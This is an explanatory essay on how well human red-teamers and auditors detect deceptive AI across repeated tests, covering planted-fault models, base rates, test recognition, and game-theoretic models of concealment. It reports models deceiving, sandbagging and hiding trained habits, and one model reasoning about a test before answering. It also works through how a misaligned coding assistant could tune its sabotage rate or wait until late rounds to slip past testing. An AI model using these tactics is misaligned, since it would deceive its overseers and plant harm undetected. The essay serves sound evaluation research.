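# How well human red-teamers and auditors detect deceptive AI behaviour over repeated interaction

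## What counts as deception by a model, and who knows what in a test

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. Before a company releases one, people look for faults by questioning it, setting it tasks and reading what it did. They mostly do this over many rounds. A round is one exchange, task or session, after which the tester can change approach. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system to make it fail or reveal a fault before others do. An auditor is a person or team that investigates a model and must reach a verdict on it.

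Testers will find an ordinary fault once they look in the right place. A misleading model may also give them a false account of what they find. If it does, the test result depends on whether they can check that account.

### Deception, error and reflex

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. It is still a lie if the other person doesn't believe it. Deceiving requires that someone end up with a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true,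 but she went out with Valentino the night before. A tester who only checked whether each sentence was true would find nothing wrong with Mary's answer.

Many philosophers also require deception to be intentional, which is hard to apply to language models because people disagree about whether they have intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) therefore adopts "functional deception", a notion biologists use for animal signals that depends on a signal's effect on its receiver, not on the sender's mind. This lets people identify deception without first ascribing intent to the system. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, similarly counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the outcome has to benefit the system.

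On this view, deception means causing a false belief in someone in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. Whether an AI model is deceptive is judged from its behaviour unless a source provides further evidence. Saying that a model "knows" something is also a claim about its behaviour, meaning that the information shapes what the model writes in more than one setting.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. This excludes much false output, such as mistakes about events after the model's training data ended and hallucinations, in which the model invents facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or dishonest but accidentally right, like the prisoner in Sartre's story *The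 Wall* who lies to his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery and then learns that he was there.

A trained reflex is harder to exclude. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows a ranking of cases from research on animals. The stick insect, which cannot stop its body from fooling predators, is at the bottom. Conditioned responses are higher up, such as the opossum that plays dead, or the dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have a theory about what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. The poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is at the top. A model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to give wrong answers to anyone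 called Alice probably belongs with the opossum.

### Why the line is hard to draw for a language model

An experimenter could test the dog by making its owner visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, the whining looks conditioned. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models the same way, by putting the model in closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They then explain why the results are so hard to interpret.

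Roleplay can make it hard to decide whether a model is being deceptive. One test in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent under the White House who must hide a security breach when the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its ramrod posture. The benchmark's rules would count that as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines doesn't deceive anyone. When the researchers showed Gemini such prompts and asked what job their author probably had, "AI safety researcher" was among its most common guesses.

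A prompt may also change what the model believes, if models can be said to have beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the claim, whereas in the MASK scenarios simply asking the model to stop roleplaying nearly always worked. A tester who labelled every "I am Qwen" a lie would have mislabelled something closer to a sincere mistake.

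Both obstacles stem from a shortage of evidence. People usually infer a belief from an action together with a desire. If a fox goes to the henhouse, and foxes want to eat, then the fox probably thinks there are hens inside. With models, nobody is sure of the desires either, and in a pure conversation the model only talks, so there are no other actions to compare with what it says. The paper is therefore more hopeful about models that act, for example by writing and running code, because their actions can contradict their reports.

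In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make a related criticism of research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend). They compare it with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, which collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings and saw that trainers had been unconsciously cueing the chimp Nim. They argue that experiments on models rely too much on anecdote, lack control conditions and often cue the behaviour too, for example by telling the model to achieve a goal at all costs.

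The critics have a point about wording cueing deception, though OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes behaved deceptively even when the wording was mild. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that, in one test about falsifying a log, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of runs when the prompt stated the goal mildly and in 21% when it stated the goal forcefully.

How much of this a tester must settle depends on the verdict required. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*), also from the UK institute, distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as that a model, with 95% probability, does not believe it has a certain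 goal. They judge the weak hope plausible and the strong one well beyond current methods. A behavioural definition is enough for the weak hope, and most of the evidence on human testers concerns goals no more ambitious than that.

### Three jobs that look alike

The most familiar part of red-teaming is trying to make a model produce something its developer forbids, and the tester can see success in the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for that model, has separate sections on disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules). OpenAI also tested the model for deceptive behaviour. It makes sense to test for deception separately, since a model that has just written forbidden instructions has hidden nothing, and a tester who is good at extracting them is not necessarily good at noticing a lie.

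Catching a false statement is different because the text itself does not show that it is false. The tester needs to learn the truth from another source and needs some reason to think the model had that information too.

Judging whether a model has a hidden goal or a hidden ability takes even more evidence, because the auditor has to infer a disposition from many outputs. Summerfield and colleagues would split this judgement into capability (can the model do this?) and propensity (does it tend to?), and evidence of one does not establish the other.

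Success at catching lies also doesn't guarantee success at finding goals. Cooney and colleagues point out that training could probably produce a model with a bad goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest. A perfect lie detector would pass this model. Conversely, an auditor can find a hidden habit without catching a lie. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden habits such as flattery and trained them to deny those habits. Their automated auditor, an AI agent that probes a model and reports on it, reliably recognised the flattering models from their ordinary replies, without needing a confession.

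### Who knows what

Testing involves informational asymmetry in both directions, meaning that the tester and the model each know something relevant that the other does not. The model may know its goal, its real ability and what it did while nobody watched. Testers can be less sure of this than interrogators of people, who can usually assume that the suspect has the answer. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many such experiments use, has little capacity to report on itself.

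The tester's side of the ledger is longer.

- **Knowing which situations are staged.** The tester wrote the scenario and can vary one sentence of it at a time, as Apollo Research did with the goal. The advantage shrinks if the model recognises that somebody is probably testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
- **Holding the true answer.** For one set of lying tests Cooney and colleagues first asked each quiz question neutrally and kept only those that the model got right. A later wrong answer was then unlikely to be ignorance.
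- **Keeping logs.** Testers can record every action. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. This record may be getting less useful: according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning of its newest flagship is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6.
- **Replaying a situation.** A tester can restart a conversation from the same point fifty times and count. One bad action might be a fluke, and a rate is harder to explain away.
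- **Comparing separate sessions.** The model in one session has no idea what it claimed in another.
- **Putting words in the model's mouth.** Some testing set-ups let the tester write the opening of the model's reply and have the model continue from there.
- **Inspecting or retraining the model.** This takes white-box access, meaning sight of the model's internal workings, or at least permission to train it. With black-box access the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

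Comparing sessions can expose a deception even when neither session reveals much alone. In *Did you lie?*, the researchers trained one model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. But when asked in another conversation to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Unlike a human suspect, the model couldn't remember the first conversation and be careful in the second.

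A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless its developer gives it a store of notes or trains it again. Without either, a tester can try a question on Monday and an improved version on Tuesday, and the same model will have no record of the first attempt. Within a single long conversation, however, the model has access to all the earlier exchanges.

Later training can remove the advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues collected transcripts in which automated red-teaming had extracted a confession, had another model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing, and trained their models on the rewritten transcripts. Confessions fell sharply, even in response to prompts not used in the training, and fell furthest when the training also penalised the original confessions. The models kept their hidden habits, so an auditor who returned with the questions that had worked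 best before would see fewer confessions and could easily conclude that somebody had fixed the fault.

### Models with a known fault

Testers can be scored only if somebody knows the right answer. Nobody knows it for an ordinary model, so researchers make planted-fault models, which they deliberately train to have a known fault. (The field calls them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.) *AuditBench* has 56 of these models, which between them have 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. Some learned their behaviour from sample conversations that display it, others from thousands of invented documents that describe it. In a blind auditing game, auditors judge models without knowing which have a planted fault.

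These models certainly have the planted fault, but it is less certain that they are deceptive. A model trained to call the sky green may still "believe" that it is blue, may now "believe" that it is green, or may just produce the word "green" on cue. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted-fault models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. They checked the written reasoning of their own 13 models and then gave them tasks unlike the training examples. The gender models built on the better of the two base models acted on the planted belief in 78% of these tasks.

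This check limits which lies the test can include, as the paper acknowledges. Verifying a hidden belief already means detecting a lie, so the test includes only lies that can be detected in some way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a similar filter. A judge model, which knows the hidden goal, labels the replies, and the researchers keep only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor also flags.

Tests with planted faults could overstate or understate human testers' ability to detect deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to perform below their real ability in a test (sandbagging). They note that a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch than theirs, because testers can read its reasoning. It might also be harder to catch if it adapts to the tester. A score on planted faults is therefore evidence about finding planted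 faults, and how far it applies to a model that picked up deception in ordinary training remains a guess.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three numbers describe a tester's position. The detection rate is the share of deceptive cases that the tester flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the tester wrongly flags. The base rate is how common deception is among the cases examined. People tend to quote the detection rate, but the value of a flag depends on all three:

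share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 5% of models are deceptive, and a tester flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tester flags 40 of the 50 deceptive ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. A pass is more reliable than a flag. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are deceptive, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 5% to a little over 1%.

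If the same tester, with the same skill, played a blind auditing game in which two models out of five have a fault, the proportion that Taylor and colleagues used, 84% of the flags would be right. Researchers need many faulty models to get useful results in reasonable time, so flags in experiments will be right more often than flags raised where deception is rare. Auditors who expect faults because they know the game includes some may also have a different false-alarm rate than they would in routine work.

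Some summary scores exclude the base rate by design. Balanced accuracy, which Cooney and colleagues report, is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases correctly passed. The tester in the example scores 0.85, but with that score seven in ten flags can still be wrong if deception is rare enough. Two of the automatic detectors in *Did you lie?* also had a median of 0.85 when models were prompted to lie, but they fell to 0.52 and 0.50, about chance, on models trained to lie.

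The base rate of deception also depends on whether one counts responses or models. AEI, a think tank, cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as finding deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of such cases, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive. If those figures describe traffic like o3's, the monitor's false-alarm rate must be near 1%, a tenth of the rate in the example. A rate per response can't be converted directly into a rate per model, because a model that deceives in one response out of fifty counts as deceptive in an audit but is honest in most single exchanges. The rate can also change for the same model, as it did when GPT-5's rose from 3.4% to 21%.

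## What repeated testing can and cannot reveal in theory

A fault that appears in one exchange out of a hundred will probably not show up the first time a tester looks, so testers repeat. Suppose the fault appears with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. A tester who runs n trials will then see the fault at least once with probability

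1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it appears in none of n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%, so testers have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials to give the same chance.

Usually the tester doesn't know the failure rate p and has to infer it from trials with no failures. If 300 trials produce no failure, a rate of 1% or more is hard to believe, because a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation is good once n passes 30 or so. With the same confidence, a thousand trials without a failure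 put the rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to about 30 failures in 10,000 uses.

The rule sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but the probability that the model is faulty also depends on the base rate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses both in an example about a company that wants to release a coding assistant. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it plants a security hole in 1% of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing. A misaligned assistant would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so the probability that the assistant is misaligned falls from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in 20,000.

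They present this argument in order to criticise it. Its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a misaligned assistant would plant holes in 1% of tasks. If it planted them in only 0.1% of tasks, it would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and after seeing it pass, the company should still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

### Where the formula breaks down

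Three hundred trials can provide far fewer independent chances to catch a fault. Suppose a tester writes ten scenarios and thirty paraphrases of each, and the fault depends on the scenario but not the wording. The tester has effectively run ten trials, and the chance of catching a 1% fault is 1 − 0.99^10, just under 10%. Similarly, running one prompt 300 times measures the failure rate on that prompt very well, but the rate on the next prompt may be quite different, as it was for GPT-5 when Apollo Research reworded the goal.

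The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure they see. If the tester recognises only a share r of failures, the chance of catching at least one drops to 1 − (1 − pr)^n. With p = 1% and r = 10%, 300 trials catch the fault 26% of the time. More trials can make up for a low r, but not for an r of zero. Kovařík and colleagues describe how Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using human judgements of whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object. A tester who couldn't tell the difference from that camera angle could have watched a thousand attempts and passed them all. A model that writes insecure code could be similarly hard to catch if each vulnerability looks like an honest mistake.

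Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. A tester who wrongly flags 1% of honest exchanges has a 95% chance of flagging an honest model at least once in 300 exchanges. A single flag after a long campaign is therefore weak evidence of deception until somebody has checked it against a log or a known answer.

### Faults that stay away from tests

The worst case for the tester is a model that misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. People have built machines like this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update, with a delay of several months programmed in to make detection less likely. Kovařík and colleagues give both examples and a third in which nobody intended the deception. Wilke and colleagues were evolving digital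 organisms and wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in the others.

A misaligned assistant that recognises every test is as certain to pass all 1,000 as an aligned one, so a clean record cannot distinguish between them. A company that started with even odds that its assistant was misaligned should, by Bayes' rule, still have even odds afterwards, and a million tests of the same sort would not change them.

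Real cases may be less extreme, with the conditions that set off the fault rare in testing but not absent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how far this can mislead a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. Triggers, the inputs on which the model is unsafe, make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in real use. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on triggers. A tester who draws m test inputs and happens to meet no trigger has seen the same thing from both models, must give both the same estimate of risk, and so is wrong about at least one. If L is the difference in average harm between triggers and ordinary inputs, the tester's expected error in the worst case is at least

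(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half the inputs in real use, and L is 1, the highest value on the scale, the error after 1,000 tests is still at least 0.11. This result does not require deceit. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers test mostly on clear roads and then sell to someone who lives where it snows.

Red-teamers don't draw inputs at random, but follow up on odd answers. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose each query in the light of earlier replies, and it is less discouraging than the abstract suggests. The proof places triggers among the inputs at random, so earlier replies give no hint of where the next trigger lies, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. But this also makes triggers just as rare in real use, on average, so the error that the theorem guarantees is correspondingly tiny.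 To make triggers both common in use and impossible to find, the paper has to add a secret, like a password, that is available in the deployment environment and that the tester can't feasibly compute. Most ways of telling a test from real work don't depend on such a secret, since a red-teamer can guess that a model reacts to a date or to an implausibly tidy file system, and change it.

White-box access makes the risk easier to estimate in the paper's final result. With a perfect probe of the model's internal state, about 9,900 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the tester in that result can also draw samples from real use, which would help a black-box tester too.

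### The price of using a secret

A model that hides a goal by behaving well gives up chances to pursue it. Game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how to calculate how much a player loses by hiding information from an opponent. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), their theory began in the early 1960s with reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

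Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out a small example. Before the first round, chance picks state A or state B with equal probability, and the state then stays fixed. Only one player, Row, learns which it is. In every round Row chooses Top or Bottom while the other player, Column, chooses Left or Right. The game is zero-sum, so Column loses whatever Row wins. Both players see the choices, but Column doesn't see the score. Row's winnings are:

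| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play only once, Row should use the secret and play Top in state A and Bottom in state B. If Column plays Left with probability y, Row wins with probability y in state A and 1 − y in state B, which averages to ½ over the two states whatever y is. Row can't do better against a Column who tosses a coin, because Row then wins at most half the time in either state. So a single play is worth exactly ½ to Row.

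If they play many times, the same strategy fails because Row's first move reveals the state to Column. After seeing Top, Column plays Right in every later round, and Row never wins again. Row's average payoff over n rounds is at most 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

Row could instead ignore the secret and choose between Top and Bottom by coin toss in every round. If Column plays Left, Row wins only when the state is A (probability ½) and the coin picks Top (probability ½), so Row's expected winnings are ¼ per round. They are the same if Column plays Right, so Row can secure this expected amount for as long as the game lasts.

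It takes more work to show that no cleverer mixture does better for Row in the long run. Let p be Column's credence that the state is A. If Row reveals nothing further, the players are in effect playing a game in which Top against Left is worth p and Bottom against Right is worth 1 − p. Row's best plan is to play Top with probability 1 − p, which earns p(1 − p) against either column. That is ¼ when p = ½, and less for any other p. Revealing a little therefore reduces Row's later winnings. If a hint moves Column's credence to either ¾ or ¼, they fall to 3/16 a round.

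Row can't keep profiting by leaking a little information in every round, because there is a limit to how much Column's credence can move. Its expected value never changes, and the expected squares of its movements add up to no more than p(1 − p) at the starting credence, which is ¼ here. Row must eventually almost stop leaking, and then earns about p(1 − p) per round at whatever credence Column has reached. The long-run value of the game is ¼ per round. Renault's bound for a game of T rounds is ¼ + 1/√T per round in this example, so Row can't average more than 0.35 over 100 rounds or 0.26 over 10,000.

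The secret is therefore worth an extra ¼ to Row in a single play, but it adds nothing per round in the long run. Repetition halves what Row can take per round, yet Column never learns which state holds. If Row tosses the coin every time, Column's credence in each state is still ½ after a million rounds.

Column can enforce the limit without guessing Row's strategy. In one method, which Elon Kohlberg proved optimal in 1975, Column keeps running averages of what Row would have won so far if the state were A and if it were B, then plays to push down any average that rises above ¼. This is possible because if Row plays Top with frequency x, Column can play Left with frequency 1 − x, which makes both averages x(1 − x), and that never exceeds ¼. An auditor could similarly list the faults a model might have and estimate, for each, how much damage the model's conduct so far would have done if it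 had that fault. The auditor could keep all those estimates low without finding out which fault, if any, the model has.

Two of Renault's other examples show that this lesson depends on the payoffs. In the first, Row loses a point in state A if the players choose Bottom and Right, and in state B if they choose Top and Left. All other outcomes score zero. Row can avoid every loss by playing Top in A and Bottom in B. This reveals the state in the first round, but Column can't use the information, so repetition exposes Row without restraining it. In the second game, Row gains nothing in the long run by revealing everything or nothing, but can secure 1 point a round by giving a hint that is accurate 75% of the time. Column becomes 75% confident of one state and then learns nothing more. An auditor who stops learning after a promising start might be in a similar position.

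The theorem assumes that both players know the starting odds, so Row knows exactly how much Column suspects. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, show that if Row is unsure of Column's beliefs, the theorem no longer holds and the game may have no value, meaning no single amount that Row can secure and Column can hold Row to. A model would rarely have accurate information about how suspicious its auditors are. The theorem also assumes that payoffs are long-run averages. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied other payoffs that depend only on how play goes in the long run and found that Row can still secure the amount given by Aumann and Maschler's formula, but the game may again have no value.

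For testers, the reliance on averages is the more serious problem. One bad round barely changes an average over 10,000 rounds, but a misaligned model may need to succeed at sabotage only once. Even in Renault's example, Row can choose by coin toss until the last round and then use the secret, collecting ½ in that round because Column has learned nothing. This raises the average over T rounds by only 1/(4T), all of it from the last round.

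### Good behaviour until the end is near

Reputation models explain when a player would wait like this. They grew out of a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that faces a series of would-be competitors, one per town. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-last town would deter no one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The next competitor should therefore expect the store to share, however often it has fought before. This is puzzling because one would expect the store to fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

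Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that this result reverses if competitors think there is even a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. A "weak" store loses by fighting, but while enough towns remain it will always fight to pass for a strong one. In their model a competitor gets b (between 0 and 1) if the store shares, b − 1 if it fights and 0 for staying out. With n towns left, a competitor stays out if the probability that the store is strong exceeds b^n. For b = ½, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps competitors out while at least ten towns remain, because (½)^10 is 1/1,024.

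In testing, the strong store corresponds to an honest model, fighting to behaving as an honest model would, and entering to running a test that uses resources. This is only an analogy, since a tester's losses and gains needn't match a competitor's, but the way beliefs change carries over. In the early rounds both the weak and the strong store would be certain to fight, so a fight is no evidence of which kind a store is. A competitor's credence that the store is strong can stay at 1 in 10 for a hundred towns, and it moves only when the end is close enough for the weak store to consider giving in. With b = ½ and three towns left, a weak store whose competitors put the chance of strength at 1 in 10 fights with probability ⅓. A fight at that point raises the credence from 10% to 25%, and a failure to fight drops it to zero. All the informative tests therefore come late, and a tester who stops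 after a run of clean results will miss them.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result with a model in which the firm loses by fighting, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They point out that past behaviour would be irrelevant to predicting future behaviour without this doubt. Because of the doubt, the firm protects its reputation until few markets are left, and the reputation is worth more the longer the firm expects to use it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applies the idea to trust. Someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point benefits more from exploiting that credibility than from preserving it. A trivia experiment with a misleading AI, described later,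 has the same pattern of late exploitation.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they built their model so that reputation is easy to destroy, which also makes it valuable. They suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by carefully choosing the small initial doubt. Game theory provides no way to identify the right doubt, so an auditor can't use these models to predict the round at which a deceptive AI would start misbehaving.

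They also analyse a case that is more encouraging for testers. If a single competitor returns repeatedly, and the store isn't sure whether that competitor would profit from entering even when the store fights, each side has a reputation to protect. In the continuous-time version of the game, a weak player on either side is certain to give in before the end if the other side holds out. A persistent tester, who might find each further test worth running whatever the model does, can therefore force the model to reveal itself where a series of one-off testers would not.

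### How well a model under test fits these games

The state in Aumann and Maschler's game and the type of store in Kreps and Wilson's never change. A model's weights don't change during an audit either, so a goal that training has put there remains. The model's behaviour is less stable. Changing the wording of a goal can multiply the rate of deception by six, as in Apollo Research's log test, so the tester is not estimating one fixed p. If the developer retrains the model after the audit, the earlier rounds were tests of a different model.

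The games' assumptions about memory fit language models less well. Row and the chain store remember every round, whereas a model that keeps no notes between sessions can't behave well in the first ninety sessions and badly in the last ten unless something in the session indicates how far along it is. The games describe one long conversation, or an agent that writes notes to itself, much better. Still, a model can behave strategically without remembering anything. Kovařík and colleagues mention weeds that evolved to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. Developers who correct a model whenever it fails a familiar test could similarly select for good behaviour on that test.

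The reputation results also depend on the player being able to foresee the end of the game. Testers can conceal how many rounds remain, but a model that never expects the end may never show them what it would do there. Testers can also rewind a conversation, which the chain store's competitors could not do. They could therefore falsely tell the model that testing is over and watch what it does, though this works only if the model believes them.

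If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise can reveal a fault. If it recognises nine out of ten, only about 30 of 300 trials are useful, and the chance of catching a 1% fault is again 26%. If all the tests share one giveaway, they may all be useless for this purpose. Recognising a test needn't be part of a plan to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a biology test whose instructions stated that high scores would prevent the model's release. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct ones. These answers are good evidence of what it does when it suspects a test of its ethics, but much weaker evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

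On this view, the ideal test is one that the model can't tell from real use. In game theory this amounts to imperfect recall, because the released copy can't remember whether it has already been tested and so has to act the same way in testing and in use. Even this doesn't restore the company's odds of 1 in 20,000 if the model is strategic. Suppose the coding assistant still faces 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, but a misaligned assistant can choose how often to plant a hole. Suppose also that it acts as if each hole after release were worth one point, that nobody catches it after release, and that it takes the number of tests into account. If it plants holes at rate q, it passes with probability (1 − q)^1,000 and then plants 10,000q holes on average. Its expected score is the product of the two, which is largest at q = 1/1,001. That is almost exactly the 0.1% rate at which the company's clean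 record left a 27% chance of misalignment.

Testing has greatly restrained this assistant, which could have planted a hole in all 10,000 tasks but plants about ten if it passes the tests. If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant would halve its rate and plant about five. The company's credence after a clean record would therefore stay at about 27%.

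## Experiments with human liars and better-informed opponents

More trials help a tester only if the tester can recognise a failure. If the failure is a lie, the tester must tell a false statement from a true one. Psychologists have tested thousands of people on this task with human liars. Economists have studied a related problem by giving one player a secret and paying the other for working it out. Most participants had no records to consult, so the experiments mainly indicate how well testers can expect to do using their own judgement and how well they learn from an opponent's moves.

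### Judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, one from each of 16 strangers. The statements lasted about 52 seconds each, and half were lies. The judges had to decide on the spot, without training and with nothing to check the statements against.

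The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so their false-alarm rate was 39%. If such judges heard 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, they would flag about 24 of the lies and 370 of the truths. About 6% of their flags would be right, compared with 5% if they flagged statements at random.

Accuracy varied little between studies. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but these extremes came from small samples. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo put the standard deviation between studies at only 4.5 percentage points. Studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were. Where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to call more of the truths lies (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). So a red team that catches more deceptive models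 than another may only be quicker to accuse, and ruling this out requires comparing their false-alarm rates.

Bond and DePaulo find that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. On average, truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But this ability is far too small for anyone who has to reach a verdict on a single speaker.

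### Experience, acquaintance and conversation

Bond and DePaulo's data include 2,842 people who meet liars at work, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In 20 comparisons where these experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts were no more accurate. Across the whole literature they were somewhat more sceptical, believing 52% of statements, compared with 56% for other people. Their experience seems to have affected their readiness to accuse people of lying more than their ability to detect it.

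Some psychologists think average scores hide a few people who are unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists quickly notice lies about feelings, and that some police officers readily notice lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, and tried to estimate how much people would differ on an infinitely long test, because lucky guessers can score well on a short one. If 1,000 people guessed every answer on a test of 16 statements, about 38 would get at least 12 (75%) right. A company that picked its red-teamers by such a test would need to test them again on new cases before trusting the scores.

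Judges detect lies slightly better when they are already acquainted with the speaker. In 21 comparisons, judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges without it. But they also became more trusting. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed 62% of statements from speakers they had already seen or heard, compared with 55% from new speakers.

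In experiments that compared judges who talked to the speaker with judges who only watched, those who took part also rated the speaker as more truthful, but there was no reliable difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths. Across separate studies, the judges who only watched were slightly more accurate, though those studies also differ in other ways. This gives an audit team some reason to have a colleague who took no part in a long conversation read the transcript afterwards, because the colleague won't have built up a rapport with the model, though they may be no better at recognising a lie.

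Judges found unplanned lies slightly easier to catch than prepared ones. Within experiments, lies were somewhat easier to tell from truths when speakers were more motivated to be believed, but comparisons across studies showed no such difference. Motivation mostly made speakers look less honest, whether or not they were lying.

That last result helps explain why asking for more judgements of the same kind is a poor remedy. If the judgements were independent, many weak ones could add up to strong evidence. With a detection rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, each flag would multiply the odds of lying by about 1.2, and 16 flags in a row would raise the probability from 5% to about 50%. But an honest person who looks nervous to one judge will look nervous to the next, so later judges may repeat the first one's mistake.

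Bond and DePaulo trace many mistakes to a double standard. People regard their own lies as minor and practical, yet imagine other liars as ashamed and anxious. They then look for signs of distress, so they miss liars who feel fine about lying and suspect truthful people who are afraid of not being believed. The stereotype is widespread; Levine (2018), a communication researcher, reviews evidence that people across cultures, religions and languages expect liars to avoid eye contact.

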